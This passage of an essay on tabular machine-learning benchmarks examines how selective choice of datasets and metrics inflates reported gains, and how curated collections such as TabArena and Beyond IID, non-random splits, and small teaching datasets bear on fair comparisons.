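| Rice | 2,540 | Features measured from photographs |
| Car | 1,152 | Labels from an artificial rule |
| Cancer | 379 | Size, and features measured from images |
| Balance | 417 | Size, and labels from an artificial rule |

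Erickson and colleagues excluded small datasets because these need different methods and more protection against overfitting, so their size limit is not a judgment of the quality of Wine or Cancer.

### Choosing datasets after seeing the scores

Suppose a new method is as good as an old one on average, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 3 points across datasets. A researcher runs both on 20 datasets and reports only the six where the new method does best. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the six largest will be about 5.6, 4.2, 3.4, 2.8, 2.2 and 1.8 points. In the paper, the new method then wins on all six datasets and leads by an average of 3.3 points. A paired t-test on those gaps gives a p-value of about 0.002, although the true mean gap is zero.

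The bias grows quickly with the size of the pool:

| Datasets tried | Average lead on the best six | Chance of six wins to report |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 points | 2% |
| 8 | 1.1 points | 14% |
| 12 | 2.2 points | 61% |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 98% |

Repeating the experiment on the same six datasets may not show that the new method's lead is limited to them. If the gaps between methods come mostly from real interactions between method and dataset, the new method is better on those six, and another team will get the same result unless it tries other datasets.

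Researchers can also select datasets openly and with good intentions. According to Kohli and colleagues, one 2021 paper on neural networks moved four datasets to its appendix because all the methods performed about the same on them, leaving 11 in the main comparison. This makes the differences between methods look larger, though it doesn't favour any particular method. If the gap between two methods is zero on those four datasets, removing them raises the average gap by 36%.

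A researcher can get a similar advantage without changing the datasets. Three performance measures, two ways of summarizing them, two ways of handling failed runs and two ways of preparing the features give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of one comparison. These choices can determine which classifier wins, as using mean accuracy or mean rank did for the four random networks. Readers can't tell whether the researcher chose the published version before or after seeing the scores, unless the researcher recorded the plan in advance or reports all the versions.

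### Decades of work on the same data

Selection can happen across a whole field even if every researcher is careful. Suppose 100 groups each invent a variant of an old method, none of them really better, and compare it with the original on the same six datasets. One or two will win on all six by chance, and those are the easiest to publish. Later researchers build on them and use the same datasets.

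The best of the 100 variants would lead the old method by an average of about 3.1 points on six datasets, 1.4 on 30 and 0.7 on 121, again with a standard deviation of 3 points. These figures assume that the variants are unrelated, and the effect is smaller in practice because real variants resemble each other.

Drummond and Japkowicz, in *Warning*, note that several researchers, including Steven Salzberg in 1997, have argued that familiarity with the UCI datasets leads to overfitting. They wrote much of the paper as a debate between two positions because they disagreed on some points. One side doubts that a method could overfit something as varied as 30 UCI datasets and calls this an open empirical question. The calculation above partly supports that side. Overfitting to 30 datasets is harder than overfitting to six, but it could still produce a one-point lead.

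The literature contains some indirect evidence of selection. Kohli and colleagues point out that papers introducing a method always show it outperforming its competitors, while independent comparisons often find that new neural networks for tabular data don't work as well as claimed. Reuse of familiar datasets could explain part of this discrepancy, but so could weak tuning of the competitors.

### More datasets or better ones

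A larger collection reduces the standard error and leaves less room to pick datasets selectively. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) uses 300 datasets, but Erickson and colleagues found that only 39 of them met the criteria for TabArena. A large collection can also contain much less information than its size suggests, because some datasets, such as Wainer's four bridge tasks and the 118 made from physics equations, are too alike to count as independent observations.

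Curation removes such near-copies but leaves fewer datasets. TabArena has 38 classification datasets. If two classifiers truly differ by 1 point on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across datasets, a test on 38 datasets has only about a 50% chance of a significant result. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask the research community for more data.

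Curation also depends on judgment. A follow-up project, *Beyond IID* (2026), reviewed the 51 datasets again and dropped two. One was too easy, since every method classified it perfectly. The other was the Pima diabetes dataset, which a historian had raised ethical concerns about in 2017. The project also tried using language models to select datasets, but they invented missing details about the datasets, and people had to make the final decisions.

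Even a careful audit may miss how the rows were collected. Arguing their more radical side, Drummond and Japkowicz cite Splice, a dataset of DNA sequences with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, although the ratio in real DNA is closer to 1 to 20. Splice is in both TabArena and the newer collection.

The wrong class ratio can change which method looks better. Suppose classifier A gets 98% of positive cases and 92% of negative cases right, while classifier B gets 92% of positive cases and 98% of negative cases right. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, both have 95% accuracy. With 20 negative cases for every positive one, A's accuracy falls to 92.3% and B's rises to 97.7%. Adding more datasets wouldn't correct this if their collectors had also balanced the classes.

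Researchers can also limit their claim to a stated domain and choose datasets from it. A researcher who develops a method for hospital data could then leave out Car and Balance without defending a claim about all tables. *Beyond IID* accepts results based on any subset of its collection that is large enough to support the claim. The medical datasets in that collection are generally small, while the financial ones are on average several orders of magnitude larger, so results averaged over both may describe neither field well.

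Limiting a comparison to a narrower domain leaves fewer datasets to choose from, but the comparison may also need fewer. If the standard deviation of the gaps fell from 3 points to 1.5, a researcher would need about 20 datasets instead of 73 for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. The researcher has to check each time whether the gaps vary less within the domain, and has to choose the domain before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the choice of domain becomes another way to select favourable datasets.

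### What curated collections still leave out

"IID" stands for "independent and identically distributed", which here means that a random split is a fair test of how people will use the method. Often a random split isn't a fair test. A hospital that wants to predict next year's admissions should test on data from a later period than the training data. If a dataset has several rows per patient and the method will be used on new patients, all of a patient's rows should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the method may simply recognize the patient.

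The *Beyond IID* project examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, including many that need something other than a random split. On two datasets with grouped rows, using random splits reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs of methods on the first dataset and a fifth on the second (Kendall's tau of 0.49 and 0.60 between the rankings from the random and correct splits).

The project also found 20 new datasets that fit TabArena's limits on size and type of split. Tabular foundation models led on the 49 datasets kept from TabArena, but the neural network RealMLP did better on the 20 new ones. Several of the new datasets are large, have many columns, or have categorical features with many different values, which may explain the difference. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, the company that develops the foundation model TabPFN, so this result went against their interest. Still,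 20 datasets are too few to settle which kind of method is better on such data.

Across all 142 datasets, two properties predicted where foundation models would do badly. With other properties held constant, the best foundation model ranked about eight places lower, out of 28, on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, and about six places lower on datasets with grouped rows. In TabReliBench, meta-features hardly helped to predict such differences, but it used at most 10,000 rows per split and divided them at random, so it couldn't have detected either effect. An interaction between dataset and classifier can therefore look unpredictable because the collection leaves out the datasets where it is easiest to predict.

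The newer collection leaves out tasks with fewer than 100 training rows, tasks with image features, and tasks that predict how long patients survive. It also excludes recommendation and time-series forecasting, which have their own benchmarks. Wine meets the minimum size, but the collection includes none of the six UCI datasets.

### Evidence other than scores

Drummond and Japkowicz question whether showing that one algorithm is better than another is worth so much effort. Both sides of their debate agree that experiments should do more than that and that no single performance measure is enough, but they disagree about how much has to change.

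Moderates want to keep score comparisons but improve them through better training in statistics and more real data. They suggest a website where people in fields such as medicine would upload a dataset and describe what they expect to find, and machine learning researchers would analyse it for free. Each dataset would come with someone who knows how the rows were collected and which mistakes matter.

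The radical side argues that the demand for scores leads researchers to neglect whatever is hard to measure. Early researchers cared a great deal about whether people could understand a classifier, but interest declined partly because nobody could measure how understandable a classifier was. This side would accept more exploratory papers, with scores as one part of an argument about why a method works.

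It also defends artificial data, which Erickson and colleagues exclude from TabArena. A researcher can add noise to a real dataset, or make one class rarer, and see which change reverses the order of two methods. Similarly, the 2021 paper that moved four datasets to its appendix generated datasets whose labels came from a mixture of a neural network and decision trees, and gradually changed the mixture to find where one network did better than another. Such experiments give a reason for the interaction, which a table of scores from unrelated datasets can't do. The moderate side objects that artificial data can lead researchers to study problems that nobody has.

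The main argument for keeping score comparisons is that persuasive ideas often fail, and without common tests other researchers would waste time on methods that don't work. That is a good reason to test a method before recommending it, but a paper can be useful without reporting a new top-scoring method.

### What small collections are good for

Large comparisons take too long to run on a method that is still changing every day. The experiments for TabArena took about 15 years of computing time, and those for *Beyond IID* took about 16 years and cost roughly $50,000. For quick checks, *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* offers a core of 45 datasets, and TabArena has a version that uses all 51 of its datasets but only one split of each.

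Tests on six small UCI tables can run in minutes and are enough to catch many mistakes. Kohli and colleagues call this kind of test an important check that a program works as intended. On Car, for example, several random networks scored no higher than the majority baseline, which was enough to show that they had failed.

Small datasets with known rules are also good for teaching. A student can work out by hand what 1R does on Balance, compare it with the multiplication rule, and see why the method fails. Erickson and colleagues suspect that many of the tiny datasets in use come from textbooks and tutorials, where having only 200 rows is an advantage.

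One dataset can also show that something is possible. A single dataset on which random forests reliably fail to beat logistic regression is enough to refute the claim that they always do, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

Erickson and colleagues go further and consider any new model worth publishing if it outperforms the others on at least one TabArena dataset. With a single split per dataset, a model can easily meet this standard by chance. If a new method were interchangeable with the 16 already there, it would have a 1 in 17 chance of coming first on each dataset, and about a 95% chance of coming first on at least one of the 51. A researcher whose method wins on a dataset should therefore repeat the comparison on new splits of it. If the method still wins, changing one property of the data at a time can help explain why.
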